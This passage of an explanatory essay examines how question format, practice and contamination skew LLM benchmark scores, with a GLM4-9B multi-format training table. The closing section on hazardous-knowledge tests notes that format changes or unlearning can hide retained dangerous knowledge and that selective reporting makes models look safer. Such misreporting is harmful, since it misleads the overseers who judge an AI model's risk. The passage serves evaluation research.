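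The last check is to let every model practise the format before the test. If brief practice recovers most of the lost score, the models were unfamiliar with the format, and the lower scores were a poor measure of their ability in the subject. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested this on GSM8K and MathQA, two related maths tests that ranked the same models differently. After each model had practised each task through a brief round of reinforcement learning, the rankings became much more consistent. Two tests whose rankings already agreed still agreed after practice, which suggests that practice didn't simply scramble the rankings or erase the differences between models.

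Fine-tuning on pairs, which raised scores on other paired tests in Ivanov and Volkov's experiment, could also directly test why tinyRe-MMLU scores match MMLU-Pro scores. If a shared ability explains the match, the training should raise ordinary MMLU-Pro scores by a similar amount. If it raises only the paired scores, the match will disappear, which would mean it depended on the models having had little practice with pairs.

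### Training models on several formats

In a training experiment, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how easily scores can differ between formats. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* took 11,842 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and used language models to rewrite each one in four formats (multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open), with three wordings per format. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

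The researchers then trained GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on some of the questions and tested it on others. One version saw only multiple-choice questions. Another saw every training question in all four formats, and so had about twice as many examples:

| | Before training | Multiple choice only | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
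| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 34.2% |
| Solved in at least one format | 76.7% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved in all four formats | 12.1% | 12.1% | 19.6% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not change the open score. The other formats show no sign that the model learned more about MMLU's 57 subjects, although the multiple-choice results alone would suggest that it had. Training on all four formats improved every score. The additional examples don't seem to be the main reason, because a version trained on 30% of the questions in all four formats, with no more examples than the multiple-choice version, also improved in every format.

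The scores before training show that a model can have similar averages in different formats while getting different questions right. True-or-false guesses are right half the time, so 62.6% corresponds to about 25% of questions answered without luck, close to the fill-in-the-blank and open scores of 25% and 27%. But the model answered only 12.1% of the questions correctly in all four formats. That figure would have been about 25% if the model had known a fixed quarter of the answers and could give them in any format, and 2% if success in each format had been independent.

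Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the rewriting. Human reviewers judged that about 8% of the rewrites in a sample had not preserved the answer, so even a perfect model would miss some questions in some format. The high share of questions solved in at least one format also overstates what models know, because a model that knew nothing could reach 50% by guessing on the true-or-false versions.

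Larger models were more consistent across formats. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats without extra training, more than the smaller model did after training on all four. If this trend continues, format may matter less for the strongest models of 2026, but the experiment included none of them. Liu and colleagues also tested the smaller model on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks. Multiple-choice training raised its multiple-choice score there from 54.3% to 56.0% and lowered its open score from 23.4% to 22.3%. These changes are small but in the same direction as the main result.

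### Ranking, tracking progress and measuring knowledge

How much these doubts matter depends on how the laboratory uses the score. A test doesn't have to measure only knowledge to rank models. An added difficulty is harmless for ranking if it lowers the scores of equally knowledgeable models by about the same amount, as the city names in Ivanov and Volkov's options roughly did. Question pairs are riskier because their effect varied widely from model to model. The most useful checks for ranking are the order of close competitors and how well the scores predict an outside measure.

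Tracking progress is harder, because scores have to stay comparable from year to year. Developers can train on a new format as soon as it becomes popular, and GLM4-9B's results suggest that such training can add several points without improving free answers. Having seen the questions before can also raise a score. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth of 16 on the rewritten 2024 AIME problems, so part of its apparent progress on the originals may have come from having seen them. A laboratory that tracks one model line over several years should keep a second format in reserve and periodically check that both show the same improvement.

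GLM4-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 63% on the same material depending on the format, and no single format shows how much of it the model knows. The questions it solves in every format give a cautious estimate, and those it solves in at least one, after a correction for luck, give a generous one. The appropriate estimate depends on how much harm an error would do, so a hospital that wants dependable answers should prefer the cautious one.

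The reverse is true for tests of hazardous knowledge. Scores on WMDP-bio fell when Ivanov and Volkov paired its questions or added cities to the answer options, but the models had not changed, so they still knew the same biology. Someone who wants dangerous information from a model has no reason to ask two questions at once or add irrelevant answer options. They can ask in whatever way works best and try again if it fails. A developer that reported only the reformatted score would make its model look safer without having changed it.

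Practice on paired questions recovered part of the lost score. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model could reveal should therefore test several formats, allow practice in each, and give most weight to the highest score after correcting for luck.

Even that score can be too high or too low. Multiple choice can overstate the danger because a model may recognise a correct option that it couldn't have produced itself. Free-response questions avoid this problem, but a model may score badly on them because it refuses to answer, even if it has the knowledge. A low score can also mislead when a developer has trained a model to forget hazardous facts. If the score falls in the format used for that training but stays high in others, the model has probably learned to avoid certain answers and still has the knowledge.
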